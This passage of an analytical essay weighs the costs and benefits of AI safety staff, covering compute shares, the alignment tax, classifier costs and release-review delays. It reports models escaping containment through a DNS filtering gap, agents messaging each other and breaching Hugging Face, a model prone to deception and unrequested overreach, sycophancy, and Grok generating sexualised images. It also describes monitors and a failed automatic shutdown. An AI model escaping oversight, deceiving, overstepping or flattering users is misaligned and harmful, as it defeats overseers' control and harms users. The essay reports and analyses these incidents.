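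The share also depends on what a company calls safety work. RLHF, for example, could reasonably count as either safety or capability work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a standard definition for agreements that would limit how much computing power companies use to make AI more capable. They consider the boundary too fuzzy to draw exactly and prefer to count doubtful cases as capability work, because companies would otherwise relabel their projects to avoid the limit. A company that wanted to look responsible would instead count as much as possible as safety work.

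In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received this share. They said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though its total use never came close to 20 per cent. OpenAI had disbanded the team by the time Fortune published its report.

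The pledge was vague. Quartz reported one person's complaint that OpenAI never settled whether it meant 20 per cent in each of four years or 5 per cent a year for four years. The pledge also referred only to the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, while the company's total was growing quickly. If that total had tripled, 5 per cent of the 2023 amount would have been only 1.7 per cent of the new total. According to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a New Yorker investigation found that the team got 1 to 2 per cent of OpenAI's compute. That might not be far short of the pledge on the reading most favourable to OpenAI, but most people who read the announcement would have expected far more, as Fortune's sources clearly did. OpenAI has since described the 20 per cent as a commitment to safety work across the whole company, although the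 announcement promised it to the new team.

Whatever OpenAI meant, a safety team that can't get chips doesn't slow other teams' work by using them. The episode suggests that when safety researchers and product teams compete for computing power, the product teams often get it.

Safety research can get more computing power from the share that serves customers instead of from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. If the extra compute for safety comes from customers, they get less service, but new capabilities arrive on the same dates. If it comes from capability research, those capabilities arrive later. Taking it from customers is the better choice when finishing the capability research would greatly improve the service they receive.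 Otherwise, it can make sense to take some from capability research too.

In one of Gan's calculations, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent without delaying any capability. If the chance starts at 25 per cent, it falls to 14. Nobody knows how much a given amount of computing power improves safety, so these numbers mainly show what follows from Gan's assumptions. But the model shows that a company can give safety research more computing power without slowing its other research if it gives its customers less.

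### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the performance, time or money lost by making a system safer. Researchers usually measure only the performance. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in a model's score on general tests:

**tax = score before safety training − score after safety training**

A positive number means the model got worse, and a negative one means it improved. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the study of the tax to 2021 work by Askell and colleagues. Interest grew again after companies began to sell reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering.

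In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured large losses in such models. They further trained s1.1-32B, an openly available reasoning model, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with suitable answers, going through the set five times. They tried two sets of answers. In DirectRefusal, which they made themselves, the model thinks very briefly, in the same fixed words each time, and then refuses. In SafeChain, from another research group, it reasons at length first. They tested the model on competition mathematics, other mathematics problems and PhD-level science questions. To measure harm, they asked it 1,000 new harmful questions and had another model judge the answers.

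| Model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training with DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered accuracy by 30.9 percentage points and left the model less accurate than before it had learned to reason. SafeChain removed about half of the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 7.1 points. For each percentage-point drop in harmful answers, the model lost about half a point of accuracy with DirectRefusal and a quarter of a point with SafeChain. The training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips.

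Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two more models, measuring accuracy on the science questions alone. DirectRefusal again reduced accuracy sharply, by about 15 points for each model. SafeChain lowered the accuracy of a model derived from DeepSeek's R1 by only one point, but its harmful answers fell by less than nine points. The other model, LIMO32B, lost eight points of accuracy with SafeChain and became slightly more harmful.

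Safety training would not necessarily lower the scores of a company's model by 7 or 31 points. Huang and colleagues deliberately used a simplified process in which safety training comes last and includes no ordinary problems. A model trained only on short reasoning and refusals at that stage may well stop reasoning at length. All three models also came from the same original model, and the competition mathematics test has only 30 questions, so a ten-point drop there means three more wrong answers. The measure of harm is also crude, since one of the paper's examples of a harmful request asks for a Spanish swear word.

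SafeChain's creators had earlier found that it could improve reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues found losses on all three. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that the tax depends on how researchers train and test a model, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must fall as the other rises.

### Cheaper ways to train for safety

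Huang and colleagues suspected that the model derived from R1 lost so little because SafeChain's answers came from a related model and so resembled its own. *ThinkSafe* (2026) uses a similar idea. It nudges a reasoning model towards refusing, collects the safety reasoning that the model then writes, and trains the model on it. Because this text is in the model's own style, training is less likely to change how it reasons about other things. On the smallest Qwen3 model, this gave better safety than a common form of reinforcement learning, with comparable reasoning and much less training time. This comparison doesn't show whether the model reasons as well as it did before training, because both methods could have made it worse.

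*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* takes a more mathematical approach. Each step of training moves the model's parameters a little in some direction. Suppose that g is the step that would most improve safety, and that u, a vector of length one, is the direction in which general performance changes fastest. The method removes the part of g that lies along u. With only one such direction, the new step is:

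**g′ = g − (g·u)u**

The new step is at right angles to u, so a small enough move should improve safety while leaving general performance almost unchanged. This isn't guaranteed, because real steps have some length and u is estimated from only a sample of the things people want the model to do. If g points almost entirely along u, little of it is left to improve safety.

Other researchers add the safety training earlier. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes mixing artificial documents about AI into the text from which a model first learns language, and reports only a marginal effect on general ability. It also counts the difficulty of adopting a method as part of the tax. This is sensible because a method that doesn't reduce accuracy can still take engineers a month to adopt if they have to rebuild their training system. Adding documents to the training text needs no new algorithm.

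*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) sets the strictest standard for avoiding performance losses from safety training, requiring the model to reason at least as well afterwards as before. Its method is designed to meet this standard by training on moderately difficult questions and using rewards that a program can check. The evidence from 2026 is good enough to reject the idea that safety training always causes large losses, but the evidence that it improves reasoning is much weaker. Most of this work also uses small or openly available models, so the loss in performance could be larger or smaller for the largest commercial models.

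### Filters on a model in use

Companies can also add a filter without changing the model itself. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are smaller models that check conversations for attempts to get round the main model's safeguards. The original version had one classifier for the user's messages and another for the model's replies.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that running the classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the cost of inference. They also raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations from Anthropic's Claude website by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. At that rate, a company with a hundred million conversations a day would refuse an extra 380,000 of them.

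A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) described a system that needs much less computing power. A simple detector called a linear probe first checks the internal activity that the model has already produced while answering, which adds very little computing. Only suspicious conversations go on to a larger classifier, which checks the user's messages and the reply together. The new system needed about a fortieth of the computing power of a large classifier that checked every conversation. In Anthropic's tests, the system that needed the least computing power was also the hardest to break. The new system refused about 0.05 per cent of real traffic, but Anthropic measured refusals differently for the two versions, so this figure isn't strictly comparable with the earlier 0.38.

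The saving comes from running the large classifier rarely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe adds 0.5 per cent to the computing power used for every conversation and a large classifier adds 24 per cent for each one it reads. If the probe passes on one conversation in twenty, the average increase is 0.5 + 0.05 × 24 = 1.7 per cent. OpenAI's monitoring also starts with detectors that use little computing power, yet it adds about 20 per cent. Its task is harder because its investigators have to follow an agent through a long series of actions, but the Anthropic result suggests that this figure could fall too.

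### The cost of safeguards and the cost of specialists

Safety work would still use staff time and computing power, and could still reduce model performance, if engineers did it instead of safety specialists. If OpenAI dismissed its safety staff and asked its engineers to keep the monitoring running, the monitors would use just as many chips. A model trained on DirectRefusal would lose the same accuracy whether an alignment researcher or a product engineer trained it. Adopting Musk's view that safety is everyone's job would change who does this work, but it would save computing power only if the engineers did less of it or found a more efficient way to do it.

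Companies without safety staff might well do less safety work. Safety specialists tend to ask for more safeguards than engineers with a deadline would choose. If a company adds a filter because its safety team insisted, it should attribute the filter's drawbacks to having the team, and in fairness also credit the team with any harm the filter prevents. But companies also have their own reasons to add safeguards. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after models it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and it would have had to respond in some way even without a safety department.

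Specialists may also reduce the computing power that the same protection needs. If a company uses 10,000 chips to serve customers, a filter that adds 24 per cent to the computing load takes another 2,400. If its safety staff then cut that to 2 per cent, the filter needs only 200, freeing 2,200 chips for other uses. That could easily be worth more than the salaries of the people who made the change. Ordinary engineers are good at reducing computing use and might have found some of the same savings. But they would have been less likely to think of reading the model's internal activity, which safety researchers have studied for years, or to know how far they could simplify the filter before attackers got through.

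## How safety reviews delay training and releases

People who complain that safety staff slow everyone down are usually thinking of a finished model waiting for a reviewer's approval before release. This wait is d in the formula. Outsiders can observe some of it, because companies announce release dates and sometimes explain why they missed them. But a late release can have several causes, and OpenAI's delays in 2026 show how hard it is to separate the effect of the people who tested the models from other causes.

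### The steps of a release review

Companies differ in the details, but a review of a new model usually goes like this:

1. Training reaches a checkpoint. Engineers save a version of the model, either partway through training or at the end.
2. Evaluators test that version. They look for dangerous abilities, try to get round its safeguards and check whether it keeps to its instructions.
3. The evaluators report what they found to a decision-maker, who may be one executive or a committee.
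4. The decision-maker lets the model go ahead, asks for fixes or holds it back. After fixes, the evaluators normally test it again.

Much of this can happen while the engineers are busy with something else. OpenAI gave outside testers unfinished versions of its o1 models from early August to mid-September 2024, while it was still training them and adding safeguards. At least some of those six weeks of testing therefore cost no calendar time. The project waits only for the part of a review that outlasts the engineers' own work, plus any repairs:

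**d = max(0, q + r − b) + f**

Here q is the number of weeks the model waits for evaluators to become free, r is the length of the tests, b is the other work the engineers have left before release, and f is the extra time they need for fixes. A three-week review that runs alongside three weeks of other work doesn't delay the release. If the evaluators spend two weeks on another model first, the same review delays the release by two weeks. If they start only when the engineers have finished, the delay is three weeks.

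Fixing problems can take longer than testing for them. In one round of testing, the UK's AISI gave OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product, changed how it enforced its policies, or retrained the classifiers that detect misuse. Skipping the tests would have saved this time before release but left the vulnerabilities in the product.

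If a model is tested early, later training can change it, so evaluators may approve something slightly different from what customers get. Some reviews also have to happen before anyone uses the model. OpenAI added a "blocking" alignment evaluation before internal use of its Astra model, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Researchers who want a new model for their own work have to wait until such a test is finished.

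Companies also have to review models that anyone can download before releasing them, because they can't withdraw them afterwards. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed such a model for the second time that summer, a week before its planned release. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the company needed more safety tests and didn't know how long they would take, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025). OpenAI released the model on August 5, about three weeks after the planned date.

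### OpenAI's slowdown in 2026

OpenAI's longest delays began in July 2026, after models it was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI immediately stopped running its leading models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each piece of work before letting it restart. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 30, 2026).

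A week later OpenAI had a different problem. On August 6, after a few days of tests, it concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It announced this the next day in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The threshold comes from its Preparedness Framework, which is OpenAI's safety framework, a written policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. A model counts as critical if it meets either of two conditions:

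- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI then paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. On August 18 it disclosed the earlier two-week pause and said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and much of the Astra work had yet to move to more secure systems. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that other research and product work continued, and that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

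OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) makes clear that the pause followed the Hugging Face breach, in which Astra had no part. OpenAI disclosed the pause after its finding about Astra, but that finding did not cause it.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28. On September 1 it confirmed that Astra was critical. In one test the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. But OpenAI now considered its safeguards strong enough, and it released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after announcing the finding. It gave the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first, so other customers could use the model before OpenAI was ready to offer those functions more widely.

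Less than three weeks later, on September 20, an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment. It used a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to query an outside chatbot for help with a research question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

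On September 25 OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and any use of those models with tools. It said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It abandoned the model that had escaped and planned to train a new one from scratch. On October 23 it said training had resumed (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*).

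On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had shown high levels of deception and tended to go beyond what users asked without checking with them.

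| What OpenAI held back | Why | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Hugging Face breach | Two weeks |
| Largest planned reinforcement learning run | New safety and security requirements | Until August 28 |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra | Critical cyber capabilities | Released 27 days after the finding |
| Training, evaluations and tool use for the most capable models | Escape on September 20 | Up to four weeks |
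| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on alignment tests | Cancelled |

OpenAI kept releasing models. Two cheaper ones, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, came out between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). GPT-6.2 Astra was released on November 17. It scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI figures quoted in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026).

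If OpenAI would otherwise have launched GPT-6.1 Astra in October, cancelling it made customers wait 17 to 47 days longer for a new Astra model. This is the best available estimate, but it's rough. OpenAI might have released GPT-6.2 in November anyway, in which case customers missed one version but got the next on time. The training pause, which lasted for most of October, could also have delayed GPT-6.1 Astra even if the model had passed every test.

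After the delay, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate of the 20 models in Gray Swan's comparison, though it isn't clear how much the extra weeks contributed. Early testers still complained that GPT-6.2 got stuck in loops and stopped before finishing tasks. OpenAI thought that some of those testers had missed its last-minute improvements.

### What caused the delays

The evaluators needed only a few days of this time to find that Astra might be critical, so r in the formula was small. OpenAI announced the result the morning after reaching its conclusion. It spent most of the next four weeks building and testing safeguards that a model with Astra's abilities needed and the company did not yet have, so f was large.

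OpenAI would probably have paused in July even without a safety department, since it had to secure its own network after the breach. The framework, however, required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Without it, the executives would have had the same test results but no written promise to act on them. OpenAI had published the first version in December 2023, when no model was close enough to the threshold for a strict rule to cause delays.

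But a company can change its own rules. *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic dropped a similar pledge to pause in February 2026. By August, OpenAI was rewriting its framework too. Its executives could have rewritten the framework first and released Astra sooner, so the decision to wait was partly theirs. The framework's cyber threshold also doesn't explain the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, because Jain gave deception and overreach as the reasons.

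OpenAI's executives may have had commercial reasons to pause, since losing experienced researchers may slow a company for much longer than a pause of a few weeks. OpenAI had recently lost its head of ethics and its head of safety systems. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom and thought that more researchers would have left without a pause.

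It makes little sense to blame safety staff for the whole delay to GPT-6.1 Astra, because the main problem was the model itself. According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), it was more prone to deception than earlier models. If OpenAI had employed no safety staff to measure that tendency, the model could have come out in October with the same fault, and customers would have discovered it while using the product.

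Safety staff are partly responsible for delays because they help decide which results are good enough, and a stricter standard means a longer wait. When OpenAI slowed work on Astra, its safety researcher Boaz Barak wrote that he was "proud that we are erring on the side of caution". Erring on the side of caution sometimes means holding back a model that would have caused no problems. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether that happened with Astra, because they can't observe what an unreleased model would have done.

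OpenAI's account of its own costs also calls for some caution, because the company gave no figures for the "great cost and delays" and had reasons to emphasise them. A pause can be good publicity, particularly if other research and products continue. Fortune (2026) observed that by September, OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be competing to look more concerned about safety without slowing down enough to lose customers.

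### Anthropic's case for carrying on

On August 14, four days before OpenAI disclosed its pause, Anthropic published a 186-page report and said that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in the report. According to Axios, Anthropic argued that these safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause.

If a company has finished its safeguards by the time a test shows that a model needs them, f is close to zero and the model can go ahead. Anthropic would also have spent staff time and money on safeguards, but earlier, while its engineers were working on other things. On this view, OpenAI had to stop because it started its safety work too late, and more safety staff a year earlier might have helped it move faster in August.

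But a company with a lower standard would also have carried on, so the lack of a pause isn't evidence of good safeguards. Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests too, after the company accidentally gave them internet access. The difference between the companies may not have lasted. At the start of September, Fortune referred to "recent training pauses from Anthropic and OpenAI", which suggests that Anthropic had paused some training by then.

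Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that pacing means companies give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to. In her view, the length of a pause isn't what matters. A badly prepared company would therefore be delayed longer than one that is ready, which gives companies a reason to prepare.

### Shorter tests

Two years earlier, OpenAI had faced the opposite criticism. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. Employees said OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but accepted the launch had been stressful for its teams.

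The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI now gave staff and outside groups days to test its new models. Some testers had less than a week for o3, compared with six months for GPT-4, released in 2023. OpenAI said it had become more efficient, partly by automating tests.

That defence has some merit, because a program can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, so a week of testing in 2025 could cover more than a week in 2023. But automated tests mostly check for problems that somebody has already thought of. One GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that testers discovered some of the model's dangerous capabilities only two months into the work. A one-week test would probably have missed them. This is one person's recollection, and neither newspaper measured how many problems the shorter tests missed or how many days they saved.

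A simple calculation shows why companies are tempted to cut testing. Suppose that a model has a 0.2 chance of a serious fault and that the fault would take 15 weeks to repair after release, as in the earlier staffing example. Suppose also that testers need m weeks on average to find the fault, with an equal chance of finding it in each week that it remains hidden, and that fixing it before release takes no time. If the project has to wait during the tests, then after t weeks of testing the total of waiting and expected repair is:

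**t + 3e^(−t/m)**

If m is one week, about 1.1 weeks of testing minimises the total delay, cutting it from 3 weeks to 2.1. If m is four weeks, every week of testing adds more delay than it saves, so the quickest choice is not to test. A company that cares only about its own speed will therefore look for easy faults and ignore difficult ones. The reasons to test for longer are harm to other people and rare failures that the company might not survive, which the formula leaves out.

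### Meta's automated reviews

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has tried to remove most of the wait for risk reviews. Its staff had long reviewed new features before release for risks to privacy, young people and society. In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of these reviews. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new or complicated problems.

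The new system is surely an improvement for a small change to a button. An hour of human review adds little there, and teams reasonably resent waiting a week for it. But it is hard to decide which changes are small, because the product team now describes its own project, and engineers who want to launch may miss a risk or understate it. The documents also showed that Meta was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

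NPR's report didn't include launch times before and after the change, or the number of harmful features that got through. Critics inside and outside Meta expected more harmful features to get through, but they had no data showing this. Meta could measure both effects. It could also send a random sample of automatically approved projects to human reviewers and record how often they disagreed with the approval, which would show whether the questionnaire was missing risky projects.

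### Whether fewer reviewers mean a shorter wait

Dismissing reviewers doesn't shorten the wait if projects still need their approval. It lengthens the queue, and often by more than people expect. Suppose that one review team handles projects one at a time, and that both the arrival of projects and the length of reviews vary at random. If λ projects arrive each week and the team can complete μ reviews a week, the standard result for such a queue is:

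**average time from request to decision = 1/(μ − λ)**

| Projects arriving each week | Reviews the team can complete each week | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.5 weeks |
| 4 | 5 | 1 week |
| 4 | 4.5 | 2 weeks |
| 4 | 4 | Grows without limit |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.7 weeks |

When four projects arrive each week, cutting the team's capacity by a tenth, from 5 reviews a week to 4.5, doubles the wait. Raising it from 5 to 6 halves the wait. A slight shortage of reviewers can therefore cause a long queue, which managers may blame on the reviewers themselves.

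The last row is closer to Meta's plan. Nine projects in ten get an immediate automatic decision, and the company cuts its review team by four-fifths. The average wait over all projects falls from a week to about a sixth of a week, but the projects that still need a person wait 1.7 weeks instead of one. Those are the riskiest projects, and in practice they would probably wait even longer, because difficult cases take more time to review than easy ones.

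A company could also abolish both the review requirement and the reviewers' jobs. Projects would no longer wait for review, but more failures would follow, and it is uncertain how many. This is the strongest version of the argument that fewer safety staff would speed up a company, but it holds only if the reviews are removed too.

AI companies don't routinely publish the length of their review queues, so these calculations are a guide to what to look for rather than evidence that it happens. The closest real example is OpenAI's experience in August. After the breach, the company had to check research projects individually before they could restart, and a significant number of those involving Astra were still waiting on August 18. It moved safety and alignment research to the new secure systems first, which left other researchers further back in the queue. As long as the safety rules stayed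 in force, more staff to check and move projects would have shortened the wait, though the researchers affected might well have blamed the rules.

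## What failures cost, and whether safety staff prevent them

A review makes up for the delay it causes only if it lowers p, the chance of a serious failure, or R, the weeks needed to repair one. AI companies don't routinely publish either number, but OpenAI has described two of its own failures in detail, and reporters and regulators have examined a third at xAI. These cases give a rough idea of R, and in all three somebody noticed the problem early.

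### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement. One of them rewarded the model when users gave an answer a thumbs-up. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) concludes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so their votes probably made the problem worse.

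Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. The update did well in automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI launched it on the strength of those results despite the testers' concerns, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

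So specialists can detect a fault and still fail to prevent it. These testers were experienced model designers, however, and may not count as safety staff. OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly looked for harm malicious users might cause. Its researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but nobody had turned that work into a test updates had to pass.

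Whether companies should generally hold back updates that make testers uneasy depends on how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. OpenAI has not published those figures, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 20 updates in 100 have a serious fault, and that testers are uneasy about 16 of those and 24 of the 80 sound ones. Holding back every update they were uneasy about would delay three sound updates for every two faulty ones.

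OpenAI fixed the problem quickly. By Sunday, April 27, it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This also removed any improvements in the update until OpenAI could rebuild them, and its account includes no estimate of how long that would take.

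OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If the April update was one of them, p was one in five, as in the earlier staffing example. But one failure in five updates is very weak evidence, compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.5 to 72 per cent. If p is 0.2 and R is a week, the expected repair time is 1.4 days. A review longer than that would slow the company down on average, even if it caught every such fault. The effect on users is a better argument for more testing than the time saved.

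After the failure, OpenAI also added sycophancy tests and decided that problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality could block a launch. Both changes could lengthen later reviews, so a failure in one project can delay the next.

### The Hugging Face breach

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 cost OpenAI far more. The company paused some training for two weeks and investigated what its models had done. By August 5 it had examined more than 7 billion log entries and used 3 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip working for one hour). That much computing is equivalent to about 7,400 chips running continuously from July 19, when OpenAI discovered the activity. Three infrastructure experts valued it at $4 million to $15 million (Forlini, 2026, *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*). OpenAI may have taken it from its existing research budget, in which case the company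 spent no extra money but had fewer chips for other experiments.

OpenAI also moved staff to security, safety and alignment work. It deactivated and encrypted the research model mainly responsible for the breach, so its researchers could no longer use it. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said it was imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

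R was about two weeks for the models that OpenAI planned to release and up to six weeks for its largest planned training run, which restarted on August 28, although OpenAI also needed some of those six weeks to prepare safeguards for Astra. Both figures are well below the 15 weeks in the staffing example. With an R of six weeks, cutting p from 0.2 to 0.1 saves 0.6 weeks of expected repair, less than the one-week review in that example.

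But that calculation covers a single project, and the breach delayed many at once. If a failure delays ten projects by two weeks each, the total delay is 20 project-weeks. Reducing the probability of that failure by 10 percentage points saves two project-weeks on average, twice as much time as the review takes. Safety work that protects shared systems is therefore easier to justify than a separate check on each project.

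The breach happened even though OpenAI employed about 200 safety staff, by Mentat's figure. The company had early signs of trouble. In late May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet and exchanging messages, which they weren't supposed to do. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, but the on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the test. The security team made some repairs in early July, and the tests resumed. The leaders of that response didn't know how significant the agents' messages were.

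OpenAI already had a system that monitored its models' written reasoning, but had not used it on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the current version of this monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke in. This estimate is probably too favourable, because OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from the breach. Still, it suggests that a shortage of specialists mattered less than where OpenAI used their tools and who heard their warnings.

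The breach happened during a test of the models' hacking ability, for which OpenAI had relaxed their safeguards to measure the most they could do. A critic could also argue that safety work caused the breach, since a company that never ran such tests would have avoided this accident. But the agents had started to communicate without permission during ordinary training in May. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded them for getting round obstacles, and cancelling the test would have left those habits in the model.

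### xAI and the Grok images

xAI is closer to a test of having almost no safety staff. For most of 2025 its AI safety team consisted of two or three people, while similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens, according to Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation. In December three senior people left: the head of product safety, the head of safety for the later stages of training, and the person in charge of the model's personality. Gold, in *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*, cites a source who said that at about that time Musk told staff that he was unhappy with the restrictions on Grok's image generator.

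A former employee quoted in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* said that xAI let the safety team go and kept little review beyond basic filters. Another said that engineers put changes straight into the product, and for a long time did so without any human review. Both spoke anonymously. Their accounts fit other reporting on how little safety work xAI did, but it is less clear how many of the safety staff xAI dismissed and how many resigned.

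In the same month, xAI built its image-editing tools into X, Musk's social network, letting anyone with an account alter photographs of real people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimates that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images over 11 days from December 29, including about 23,000 that appeared to depict children. Musk said that he knew of no naked images of minors and that Grok refuses illegal requests.

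Safety staff at X had repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal images of children or celebrities. Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that the safety staff had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact. X's usual filter compares pictures with a database of known illegal images, so it would not automatically catch a picture Grok had just made. One worker on the image generator had been seeing requests to undress people since the spring, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90 per cent of them.

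xAI first restricted image generation to paying users. On January 14 it said that it had stopped Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). Users in the United States could still make such pictures in the separate Grok app. Reuters also found Grok producing sexualised images of people after users had said that the subjects did not consent, as The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) recounts.

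Regulators responded quickly but have been slow to reach conclusions:

- **Britain:** Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation on January 12. It can impose a fine of £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open in October, with no finding against X.
- **European Union:** On January 26 the Commission began to examine whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). It had not reached a decision by early December, when an EU ban on "nudification" tools took effect.
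- **Elsewhere:** California's attorney general and the Malaysian authorities opened investigations, and India ordered X to review Grok.

xAI also faces private claims. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, asked the High Court in July to make the company build permanent safeguards into Grok, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*. The eventual bill could be large or quite small. In lost development time, R seems to have been low, since restricting one feature needn't hold up work on the next model.

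The failure may even have helped xAI grow. Average daily downloads of Grok were 72 per cent higher from January 1 to 19 than in the same part of December, and the app rose from dozens of places below ChatGPT into the top ten of Apple's list of free apps. Some of the people who downloaded it had presumably heard of Grok because of the scandal. A manager who looked only at downloads could conclude that the missing safeguards had helped the business.

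xAI had also built Grok quickly. Musk founded the company in 2023, when the leading laboratories were years ahead. But one of the former employees said that it was "stuck in the catch-up phase". It released new versions very fast, he said, without ever making a leap beyond OpenAI or Anthropic. If xAI saved time by neglecting safety, the time it saved did not put it in front.

More safety staff might still not have put xAI in front. The same employee said that arguments among its leaders over which features to build sometimes stalled progress. Fortune (2026) reported that in March xAI paused Macrohard, its project to build an AI agent that could do any office job, when the project's leader left after a few weeks.

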